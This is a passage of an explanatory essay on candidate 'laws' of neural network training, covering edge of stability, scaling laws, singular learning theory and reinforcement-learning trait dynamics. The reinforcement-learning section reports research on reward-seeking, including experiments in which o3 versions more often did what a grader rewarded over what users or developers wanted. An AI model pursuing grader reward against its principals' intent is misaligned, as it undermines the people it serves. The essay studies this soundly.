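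These concepts don't yet form a connected system. In mechanics, a physicist can add the pulls of several bodies on a comet. In plain gradient descent, the gradients from different training examples add in the same way, but with Adam the resulting steps generally don't add. The components of the linear network develop independently only from special starting weights. The formula for σ, the number κ and the rule for learning rates come from separate calculations, and no general law connects all three in a realistic network.

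Some approximations also have better error estimates than others. Chizat and colleagues proved how closely a lazy model follows its linear approximation. The original theory of μP describes what happens as the width approaches infinity, but doesn't give the size of the error at a width of 4,096. Simon and colleagues hope to fill such gaps with their Discretization Hypothesis. It states that finite networks approximate infinite ones, as a weather forecast on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere, and that making a network smaller saves resources but typically worsens its performance. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. The problem with batch size shows, however, that an infinite network can be a poor guide to a finite one when other quantities are also large.

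Critics of the proposal complained in 2026 that most of the theory explains facts people already knew, and that μP is almost its only practical success. They also said engineers could have found μP by experiment or from a toy model. Good concepts should make derivations short, so a simple derivation doesn't count against the theory. The point about experiment is more serious, because a rule found by trial and error would be just as useful even if its theoretical explanation were wrong.

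The critics also noted that learning mechanics doesn't aim to work out the algorithm inside a particular trained network. This is mostly true, although theories of training have had some success with small networks that add numbers, a task that mathematicians could already describe exactly. For a language model, a theory of motion would still need a description of the data to predict what the network will learn.

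## How well the laws found so far predict training

The case for a new framework depends on its fourth premise, that neural networks have regularities simple enough for good concepts to exist. Researchers have found several candidates, some of them very accurate. But Kepler's laws were also very accurate, and they didn't explain the planetary motions they described. So for each regularity, we need to ask whether researchers have only observed it or can also derive it from the update rule and the data.

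### The edge of stability

The curvature of the loss is the rate at which its slope changes as a parameter moves. Suppose that a single parameter θ has the loss ½λθ², a bowl with curvature λ and its lowest point at zero. The slope is λθ, so one step of gradient descent moves θ to

θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Every step multiplies θ by the same factor. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so θ jumps across the bowl but lands half as far from the bottom. With a curvature of 200, the factor is −1, and θ jumps between the same two points forever. With a curvature of 210, it is −1.1, and after 50 steps θ is 117 times as far from the bottom as it was at the start. The swings die out only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 for this learning rate.

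A real network has different curvatures in different directions, and the largest is its sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness can rise to 2/η during training, whereas optimisation theory had traditionally assumed that training works because the sharpness stays below that value. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them to compute each step. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they called progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rose until it reached 200, which is 2/η for that rate. The parameters then began to oscillate with growing amplitude, as in the bowl, and the loss jumped after about 215 steps.

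In the network, the sharpness stayed close to 200 and the loss kept falling, though unevenly, whereas in a bowl the swings would have kept growing. The researchers named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate partway through a run, the threshold rose from 200 to 300 and the sharpness immediately began to climb to the new value. With momentum, where each step keeps a share β of the previous one, the threshold becomes (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 for β = 0.9 and a learning rate η of 0.01. The sharpness stopped rising at the calculated value for each setting they tried.

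An engineer can therefore predict where the sharpness will stop from one or two hyperparameters, without knowing anything about the images. The calculation for the bowl explains why the swings begin at 2/η, but it doesn't explain why they stop growing. A loss with two parameters shows what is missing:

L = ½yx² − εy

This is a simplified version of an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. We can picture a valley, with x as the distance from the valley floor and y as the position along it. The curvature across the valley is also y, so the valley gets narrower as y increases. The number ε is small and positive. Gradient descent gives

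x → (1 − ηy)x

y → y + η(ε − ½x²)

While x is small, y rises by ηε at every step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 2/η, x swings with growing amplitude. When x² exceeds 2ε, the bracket in the second line becomes negative and y starts to fall. Once y drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. The term ½x² arises because the curvature changes along the valley. Traditional analyses leave this term out because they treat the curvature as fixed. According to Simon and colleagues, Alex Damian and colleagues gave a quantitative account of this mechanism for more general losses in 2022.

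### Replacing the jagged path with a smooth one

The individual swings are hard to predict, especially when a network swings in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged them out instead. In the valley, y stays near 2/η over many steps, so x² must average 2ε. We can then forget the swings and keep only their average effect. For a network with parameters w and sharpness S, swinging in one direction, this gives a smooth path called the central flow:

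dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Below the threshold it is zero, and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps. At the threshold, if descending the loss would raise the sharpness further, σ² takes the one value that holds the sharpness still:

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|²

In the valley this formula gives 2ε again. The flow also predicts that the swings add σ²/η to the average loss. With a learning rate of 0.01 and σ² = 0.002, they add 0.2. These predictions have no constants that researchers can adjust to fit the run.

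Cohen and Damian's team tested the central flow on six kinds of network, including a transformer. Three learned to classify a subset of CIFAR-10 and three to sort sequences of numbers. The team started each real run, its central flow and a plain flow without the sharpness term from the same parameters, then measured how far each flow drifted from the real run. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second direction reached it at about 3,600. After the first crossing, the plain flow moved steadily away from the real parameters, while the central flow stayed close. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the size of the swings in each direction.

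Researchers can use the central flow to predict how a change would affect training. Raising the learning rate η makes the parameters move faster, but it also lowers 2/η, which shrinks the region they can travel in. The team derived a similar flow for RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum. When they removed the term that penalises curvature, the flow entered sharper regions, where it took smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. RMSProp therefore gets some of its speed from avoiding sharp regions, which is hard to see from its update rule.

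The flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and large spikes in the loss can make it diverge from the actual path of training. It is also less accurate for units that have a sharp corner, such as the max(0, ·) of the two-parameter network, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Computing the flow takes so much computation that the team could test only small networks. The largest limitation is that the flow assumes every step uses all of the training data. In the 2021 experiments with random batches, the sharpness did not level off at any fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size strongly affected it.

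### How much of the edge of stability follows from theory

Cohen and colleagues observed that the sharpness stays at 2/η and built this into the central flow without deriving it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already proved, for one simple function, why training ends with a sharpness just below this threshold. Berthier found a more general setting in which gradient descent should approach the central flow. In this setting, the loss has a steep-sided valley with a weak slope along it, of relative size ε. Gradient descent crosses the valley floor at every step. If ε is 0.0001, the swings grow and shrink in a cycle that takes on the order of 100 steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 10,000. The central flow describes only the movement along the valley.

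Berthier calls the result a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method matches terms of equal size without proving that the remainder is small. He must also assume that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. This assumption can fail in the valley example if x starts at exactly zero, because x then stays at zero and nothing stops y from rising past the threshold.

*Edge Flow*, a rival model from 2026, keeps the cycle that the central flow averages away. According to *Edge Flow* (2026), it reproduces the way the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow simply holds it at the threshold. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, showed that such differences need not mean that one model is wrong. They derived both the central flow and another model, the rod flow, from a single function of two points w and w′:

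L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

If this function is stationary at a pair of points, either the points coincide and training has stopped there, or training jumps back and forth between them. The rod flow and the central flow both average over these jumps. Regis and Chewi point out that the function matches one that physicists call an action and use to derive motion in discrete steps. The comparison with mechanics therefore has some mathematical content beyond renaming the loss a potential.

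The same derivation produced flows for Adam with its usual settings. In tests on three small networks, these flows stayed about six to thirty times closer to the real path than a flow without the oscillations. With plain gradient descent, the error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold, then doubled when a third did. Regis and Chewi still used all the training data at every step, and they haven't proved how closely the flows must follow the real path.

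Progressive sharpening has much less theory behind it. Simon and colleagues report proofs for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness rose less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that sharpening occurs only if a network starts below the sharpness at which it would naturally settle and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase.

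For large language models, researchers have to replace the sharpness with measures that take less compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) followed one such measure in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The measure fell quickly at first and then rose through the rest of training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also found that language models move into flatter regions early on. It attributed the instability engineers see when the starting learning rate is too high to the initial sharpness.

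Engineers usually lower the learning rate while training a language model. This should let the sharpness rise, as it did when the 2021 team lowered their learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested this on saved copies of five language models by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. The models became more sensitive to the noise as the learning rate fell. The paper links this sensitivity to the loss of earlier abilities when engineers fine-tune a model that has trained for very long. The results support the prediction that sharpness rises in large models as the learning rate falls, but the paper didn't test whether it stops rising at a calculated value.

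### Scaling laws

A scaling law for data usually has the form

L(D) = E + B/D^α

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, B sets the size of the reducible part, and the exponent α determines how fast that part shrinks.

Suppose E is 1.5, α is 0.185, and the loss is 2.5 after training on 10 million tokens. Training on ten times as much data multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.185, or about 0.65.

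| Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 100 million | 0.65 | 2.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.43 | 1.93 |
| 10 billion | 0.28 | 1.78 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times the data. The forecast also depends on using the correct form of the law. Someone who had only the first two measurements and assumed E was zero would predict a loss of 1.60 at 10 billion tokens instead of 1.78.

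Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented power laws for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Power laws remained useful, but the original fits had been a poor basis for this expensive decision.

A good fit doesn't show why the loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several possible causes, including the dimension of the data, superposition, and power laws already present in the task. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney (2022) solved a model of the last kind, in which random features turn a power law in the data into one in the loss. Performance in that model levels off when the data's power law ends. But engineers can't use this to forecast a language model's loss unless they know what to measure in the text.

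Predicting the exponent of a loss curve before training is a much harder test than fitting it afterwards, because researchers choose a fitted exponent to match the curve, while one calculated from other measurements can turn out wrong. Newton's theory passed a similar test when he derived the powers in Kepler's third law from the way gravity weakens with distance.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. They found that it falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, random noise in these connections has a size of about 1/√D, so a model can detect a connection only up to the distance n* at which

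n*^(−β) = 1/√D, or n* = D^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much a longer context helps a reader guess the next token. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum roughly as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, then its reducible loss falls as n*^(−γ), and substituting for n* gives

α = γ/(2β)

For simple stories, β is about 0.88, so a hundred times as much data lets the model use context about 14 times as far back.

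The researchers trained two transformer designs on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and on Wikipedia articles. They fitted exponents to increasingly long stretches of the loss curve, rather than relying on a single measured exponent, and checked whether the 95 percent intervals overlapped with the prediction.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted α | Stretch of the loss curve that agrees |
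|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | Up to 10 of the first 12 points |
| Wikipedia | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | All 8 points |

The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths, which look quite different, should become one curve after rescaling the loss by n^γ and the data by n^(2β). The rescaled curves did approximately match for both kinds of text. This is a more demanding test than predicting the exponent, because a theory that got the exponent right by luck would be unlikely to pass it too.

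However, the exponent is not entirely independent of neural networks. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models because nobody can count every possible long context. Several different designs, including one that only counts word sequences, gave consistent values, so it is more likely that γ is a property of the text. For one design trained on TinyStories, the curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would predict an exponent of 0.25, but the measured loss still fit an exponent of 0.185. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy.

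The theory covers training in which data are the only bottleneck, and the experiments tested connections across a few tens of tokens. Today's largest models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. In the Wikipedia text, the connections already followed a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The formula also shouldn't hold for shallow networks, which learn too slowly to use all the available context. Another 2026 study, by Barkeshli and colleagues, found power-law scaling when training on artificial data with no explicit power law, so the mechanism in the theory may be only one of several.

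### Quantities that training conserves

The constant difference of squares in the toy network follows from a symmetry. While the hidden unit is positive, the output is abx, where a and b are the two weights. The loss depends only on the product ab, so doubling a and halving b leaves it unchanged, as does multiplying a by any other positive number and dividing b by the same number. A continuous family of changes that makes no difference is a symmetry. If we apply a very small change of this kind, the effects of a and b on the loss must cancel, so

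a ∂L/∂a − b ∂L/∂b = 0

In continuous gradient descent, a changes at the rate −∂L/∂a and b at the rate −∂L/∂b. It follows that

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2(a ∂L/∂a − b ∂L/∂b) = 0

This holds for any data. Physicists use the same reasoning in Emmy Noether's theorem, which connects the conservation of energy, for example, with the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time.

Real training takes finite steps. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab, a step changes a to a − ηbG and b to b − ηaG. Squaring and subtracting gives

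new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²G²) × old (a² − b²)

In the toy network's first step, with a learning rate of 0.05, G is −8 and the factor is 0.84, so the difference drifts from −0.75 to −0.63. By the end of training, it is about −0.61. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it would end at about −0.74. For this law, we know the condition under which it is exact and the size of the error when that condition fails.

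The error can also be useful, because it can lead training to a flatter solution. At a perfect fit, this network's sharpness is 8(a² + b²), which is smallest when a and b are equal, and finite steps make the two weights more equal as long as ηG is not too large. In this example, the failure of the conservation law is therefore related to the drop in sharpness at the edge of stability.

The conserved quantity depends on the training rule as well as the symmetry. In an idealised version of Adam that moves both weights by the same amount, a² − b² changes even with tiny steps, and a − b stays constant instead. From the same start, the toy network would end at exactly a = 1 and b = 1.5, while continuous gradient descent reaches a different solution.

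Larger networks have similar symmetries. If a hidden unit is the same kind as those in the toy network, we can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. Because of this symmetry, the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant in continuous gradient descent. Simon and colleagues list further examples in attention and in layers that rescale their inputs, and report that random batches weaken these laws slightly and predictably.

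These are the best-derived laws of training, but they leave most of it undetermined. A hidden layer of 4,096 such units, each with 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, has about 33.6 million weights but only 4,096 constants of this kind. The constants are the same whether the network learns to translate or to classify images.

### Whether different networks learn the same representations

Theorists have partly derived one regularity in representations. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported that, late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer gathers the examples of each class into a tight cluster, and the clusters are equally far apart. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Simon and colleagues say that theorists have since explained this "neural collapse" for networks trained with cross-entropy and a little weight decay. Two very different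 classifiers should therefore end up with the same geometry. But we can learn little from this similarity about what the classifiers have learned, because a perfect collapse would put cats as far from dogs as from trucks.

A broader claim is that networks of different designs, trained on different data, increasingly represent the same relations between things. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that the better a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of captions matched vision models' arrangement of the corresponding pictures. They suggested that both kinds of model were approaching a shared statistical representation of the world.

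Two networks rarely have units that correspond one to one, so researchers have to choose what to compare. Suppose one network represents each of six pictures by a single number, with two cats at 0 and 1, two dogs at 10 and 11, and two trucks at 30 and 31. A second network swaps the numbers for the dogs and the trucks. Every picture still has the same nearest neighbour, so a measure based on nearest neighbours would give a perfect score, but one based on all the distances would give a lower score because only the first network places cats closer to dogs than to trucks.

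A network's size can also create agreement by chance. If a network has at least as many units as there are test pictures, weighted sums of its activations can usually reproduce any set of one number per picture. A measure of how well one network's activations predict another's would then give a perfect score even if the two networks had nothing in common.

In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled inputs. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs they placed close together, even when one handled images and the other text. This supports a narrower regularity than the original hypothesis proposed, and nobody has derived it from the training process. The nearly identical pictures from differently designed image generators are in one respect more convincing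 evidence of similarity, because people can compare them directly without choosing a measure of hidden activations.

### How far each law reaches

The fourth premise is true in at least some cases, because simple laws hold in networks too complicated to follow weight by weight. But the laws with the best derivations tend to constrain training the least, and engineers rely most on scaling laws, whose exponents they usually have to measure. The laws also have few quantities in common. For example, sharpness doesn't appear in the formula for scaling exponents, and the text statistics β and γ don't appear in the equation for the central flow.

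| Law | Status | Where it holds | Known failures and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings begin when the curvature exceeds 2/η | Derived | Quadratic losses; a good guide to when swings begin in small networks | Can't explain why real training doesn't diverge |
| Sharpness tends to rise during training | Observed; proved for deep linear networks | Many small networks; indirect measurements in language models | Early language model training; the end of training with cross-entropy |
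| Central flow | Derived informally, assuming that sharpness stays at or below 2/η | Small, smooth networks that use all the data at every step | High learning rates, units with sharp corners, large spikes; no version for random batches |
| Loss falls as a power law | Observed; derived in simplified models | Wide ranges of data, model size and computing power | Levels off when another resource runs short; forecasts depend on the fitted form |
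| Data exponent α = γ/(2β) | Derived from measured properties of text | Two small datasets and contexts of a few tens of tokens | Shallow networks; no test at the scale of current models |
| Conserved differences of squared weights | Derived from symmetry | Continuous gradient descent | Finite steps, random batches and Adam |
| Neural collapse | Observed; derived under certain conditions | Classifiers late in training | Contains no information about how classes are related |
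| Similar representations | Observed | Nearest neighbours, including between images and text | Most agreement about the overall arrangement disappears after correction for chance |

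## Other forms a framework could take

The laws tested so far mostly concern parameters, losses and curvatures, because many of the people who found them treated training as a kind of motion. Other researchers start from different quantities, such as the volume of parameter settings that work well, a network's estimate of the hidden state behind its data, or the share of a model's responses that show a certain trait. Some would pattern a framework on biology rather than physics.

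### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. In this theory, a solution is simple if it still works when we set its parameters imprecisely.

Call the amount by which a parameter setting's loss exceeds that of a nearby solution its extra loss. The volume of settings near the solution with an extra loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller, and researchers call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient. If there is one parameter, w, and the extra loss is w², the settings with an extra loss below 0.0001 span a range 0.02 wide, and λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, the range is 0.2 wide and λ is 1/4, so w can be less precise. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*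 (2025) explains, but in a neural network it can be much smaller. The two-parameter network from the beginning has a λ of 1/2 at a perfect fit, not 1, because its loss depends only on the product of its weights.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every parameter setting and shifts its confidence towards those that fit the data. With n examples, it can distinguish average losses that differ by about 1/n. The plausible settings around a solution therefore fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this is λ log n. Adding a term for the fit to the data gives the approximation

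F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's loss and the logarithm is natural. The learner puts most of its confidence where F, the free energy, is lowest.

Suppose a complex solution has a λ of 50 and a simple one has a λ of 10, but the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01. The complex solution's first term is then smaller by 0.01n, and its second term is larger by 40 log n.

| Examples | Saving from lower loss | Cost of complexity | Preferred solution |
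|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | Simple |
| 43,000 | 430 | 427 | Nearly equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | Complex |

The complex solution therefore becomes more probable than the simple one only beyond about 43,000 examples. The change is abrupt, because a difference of g in F makes one solution e^g times as probable as the other. As the number of examples increases by about 1,000 around this point, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it.

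This could explain why networks seem to learn in stages. But the deep linear network also learned in stages, even though its data never changed. So researchers have to assume that training longer acts somewhat like adding data in order to apply the free energy formula to a single training run.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by adding random noise to the trained parameters and measuring how much the loss rises. The formula in *Structural Inference* (2025) is

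estimated λ = nβ × (average loss with noise − loss without noise)

where a larger β confines the noisy parameters more tightly to settings with a low loss. For an extra loss of w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives 1/2.

The largest test, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model's estimated λ with how far they could compress it before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher λ tended to be harder to compress. When the researchers compressed models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. They also proved that λ log n is approximately the extra length needed to describe the data by first describing a model, which links the theory to compression bounds on generalisation.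 These results give λ some of the support that mass has, though a correlation is weaker evidence than two methods giving the same number.

A more direct test is to change λ and see what the network learns. *Patterning* (2026) trained a small network to check whether parentheses balance, a task where several algorithms fit the training data perfectly. The researchers could influence which algorithm the network learned by adjusting the data to favour the λ of one over another. They also used susceptibilities, which measure how strongly a part of a network responds to a small change in the mix of training data. *Structural Inference* had introduced these for language models and used them, in a model with 3 million parameters, to separate the attention heads that continue repeated text from heads with other functions. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*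 (2026) cites work that estimated λ for single parts of a network to follow attention heads as they specialised.

Mathematicians know the exact λ for deep linear networks and several other models. For the rest, the estimates are hard to check. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that it is difficult to tell whether the noisy sampling has run long enough, and its own exact method handles only functions of two variables.

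A deeper problem is that engineers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under any smooth relabeling of the parameters. This is a useful property for a measure of complexity, and sharpness lacks it. But changing the units of one parameter can change the path gradient descent takes, so λ alone can't determine where training goes.

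### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics studies how much of the past a predictor must remember to forecast the future as well as possible. The physicist James Crutchfield and others developed it from the 1980s onwards. Despite its name, it has little to do with forces. Its basic quantities are the hidden states of whatever produces the data and a predictor's beliefs about them, meaning the probability it gives to each state.

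Suppose a machine prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats this forever. The second bit of each group is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. A predictor could discard the first bit without forecasting the second any worse, but it could not then predict the third. The best predictor must therefore keep more information about the machine than it needs to forecast the next bit.

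In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues looked for such beliefs in small transformers. One of their machines had three hidden states, so a belief about it corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The beliefs that its possible outputs can lead to form a fractal, which the researchers could calculate without looking at a network. They found the same fractal in weighted sums of a trained network's activations. For the bit-printing machine, they had to combine activations from several layers, probably because the last layer only needs to contain the forecast of the next bit.

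The theory correctly predicted a detailed shape in the activations from the data alone, whereas interpretability researchers usually find a direction first and interpret it afterwards.

Bayes's rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues calculated how a single attention layer could approximate the updates within this limit of the architecture. Their equations predicted the layer's attention pattern and the shapes in its activations. The researchers also found that later layers refined the approximation.

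In 2026 Shai and colleagues studied transformers trained on data from several hidden machines at once. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049 possible combinations of states, so a joint belief about them takes 59,048 numbers, whereas separate beliefs about each machine take only 20 in total. When the machines were independent, the transformers represented them separately, in directions at right angles. Early in training they did so even when the machines influenced one another and separating them reduced accuracy somewhat. This gives the theory a rule for combining simple parts, which a framework needs.

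The experiments depended on knowing the machine that produced the data, but nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English. A network of limited size also couldn't track every possible belief about what an author knows and intends, and the theory doesn't determine which beliefs the network will drop.

Computational mechanics also specifies what information a predictor keeps, but not which concepts it uses to represent that information. In the simulated solar systems, given the star's pull, a network could predict a planet's path either from the planet's position and velocity or from the ellipse of its orbit and its place along that ellipse. Both descriptions contain the same information, so the theory gives no reason to expect the network to use a concept of force.

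### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to continue text, engineers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a theory of this stage, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantitatively describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

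Biologists have long used equations for similar problems. The best known is the replicator equation, which *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes as

d(log x)/dt = f − f̄

where x is the share of the population with a trait, f is the trait's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. In reinforcement learning, the population consists of the responses a model might give, and the reward acts as fitness. The same equation also describes a Bayesian learner if x is the learner's confidence in a hypothesis and f − f̄ is the rate at which evidence for it builds up.

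Actual training can follow a slightly different rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers GRPO, a common method that compares several responses to the same prompt. After each batch, a behaviour's log-weight θ, which determines how likely the behaviour is, changes by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, Ā is how far their reward exceeds the group average, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The extra factor π is there because training can reinforce a behaviour only when it occurs. If a behaviour has only one alternative and keeps the same advantage over it, reaching half of all responses takes about eight times as long from a starting share of 1 percent as from 10 percent. Under the replicator equation, it would take only about twice as long.

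The factor π can also amplify traits that don't affect the reward. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes two ways to complete a coding task, happily or in distress, that earn the same reward. Suppose a model fails in 70 percent of its attempts, succeeds happily in 20 percent and succeeds in distress in 10 percent. Under the replicator equation, happy successes would remain twice as common as distressed ones. Under the GRPO rule, if each outcome has its own log-weight, the ratio grows to about 14 to one by the time failures have fallen to 1 percent, with happy successes making up about 92.5 percent of attempts and distressed ones 6.5 percent.

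The Beam team compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. Many safety-relevant behaviours were already present before reinforcement learning, but their frequency could change dramatically. The team predicted these changes more accurately by combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. In principle, an engineer could measure both before an expensive run and avoid one that would make an unwanted behaviour common.

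The same rule roughly explains why variety should favour general strategies. Suppose each of N environments has its own shortcut, and one general strategy earns the same reward as the shortcuts in every environment. Training reinforces each shortcut in only 1/N of the batches but can reinforce the general strategy in all of them. If the general strategy starts as a share p of responses, and each shortcut as a share q of responses in its own environment, the general strategy grows faster at first when N is larger than q/p. A general strategy that appears in one response in a thousand could therefore outgrow shortcuts that appear in one in ten if there are more than about 100 environments. The boundary N = q/p is a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* found an approximately straight boundary in a toy model of reward-seeking.

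The evidence about real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been less varied, which would fit the theory, but comparing two different models can't show whether that explains the difference. Training copies of one model on different numbers of environments would be a better test.

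The equations also need a definition of a trait. In a population of animals, genes pass from parent to offspring in recognisable units, but behaviours in a network share parameters, so reinforcing one can strengthen or weaken another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) represents this with a coefficient for each pair of responses, which measures how much learning from one changes the probability of the other. A language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, so the equations are useful only if researchers can group them into a few strategies.

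Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that better concepts for language models would probably match what training selects. His candidate is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with a similar picture, in which circuits compete to survive gradient descent, but became dissatisfied with it because its predictions changed greatly depending on what counted as a circuit and what counted as its environment. He now thinks the main problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, and suggests looking for parts of the network that training strengthens or weakens together. A theory of selection can therefore be quite precise about how often a model cheats, which people can count, but vague about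 what is spreading inside the model.

### Trained networks as organisms

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The title refers to a comparison with evolution, which follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms. Training algorithms are also simple, and the researchers expected the mechanisms inside a trained model to need careful description, as an animal's organs do.

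The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute and traced how its features affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, whereas the small network adds by rotating points around a circle. If two networks can do arithmetic in such different ways, a researcher may learn more by examining each one than by looking for a law of addition.

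Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relied on a learned dictionary of features, so the doubts about whether such features are a model's natural parts apply to it too. Anatomists had less trouble identifying parts, because they could usually agree on the boundaries of an organ such as the heart.

Naomi Saphra has criticised interpretability for studying only finished networks, which she calls "interpretability creationism". Biologists explain many features of animals by their ancestry, including some that no longer have a use, and Saphra thinks we should explain the parts of a network by its training history. For example, some units in image classifiers respond to a single class of image, and researchers had found that removing them from a trained classifier did little harm. In 2023 Omkar Ranadive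 and colleagues found that such units appear in the first few passes through the data, when the network depends on them, and then mostly fade. Those that remain are left over from early training, and someone who studied only the final network might invent a purpose for them.

Researchers can also rerun a network's training with one change, which biologists can rarely do with evolution. In another 2023 study, Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads suddenly begin to connect grammatically related words, and the model's grasp of grammar improves soon afterwards. When the researchers prevented these connections throughout training, the model failed to acquire some grammatical abilities. When they prevented them only briefly at the start, the final model was better than usual. These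 experiments give stronger evidence about what the connections do than a description of the finished network could.

The comparison with evolution has limits. Evolution acts on a population through random mutations, while ordinary training changes a single network in a direction calculated to reduce its loss. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution because it samples many responses from the model. But Saphra's point about history doesn't depend on a close match, because a network could contain leftovers from earlier in training even if nothing in training resembled natural selection.

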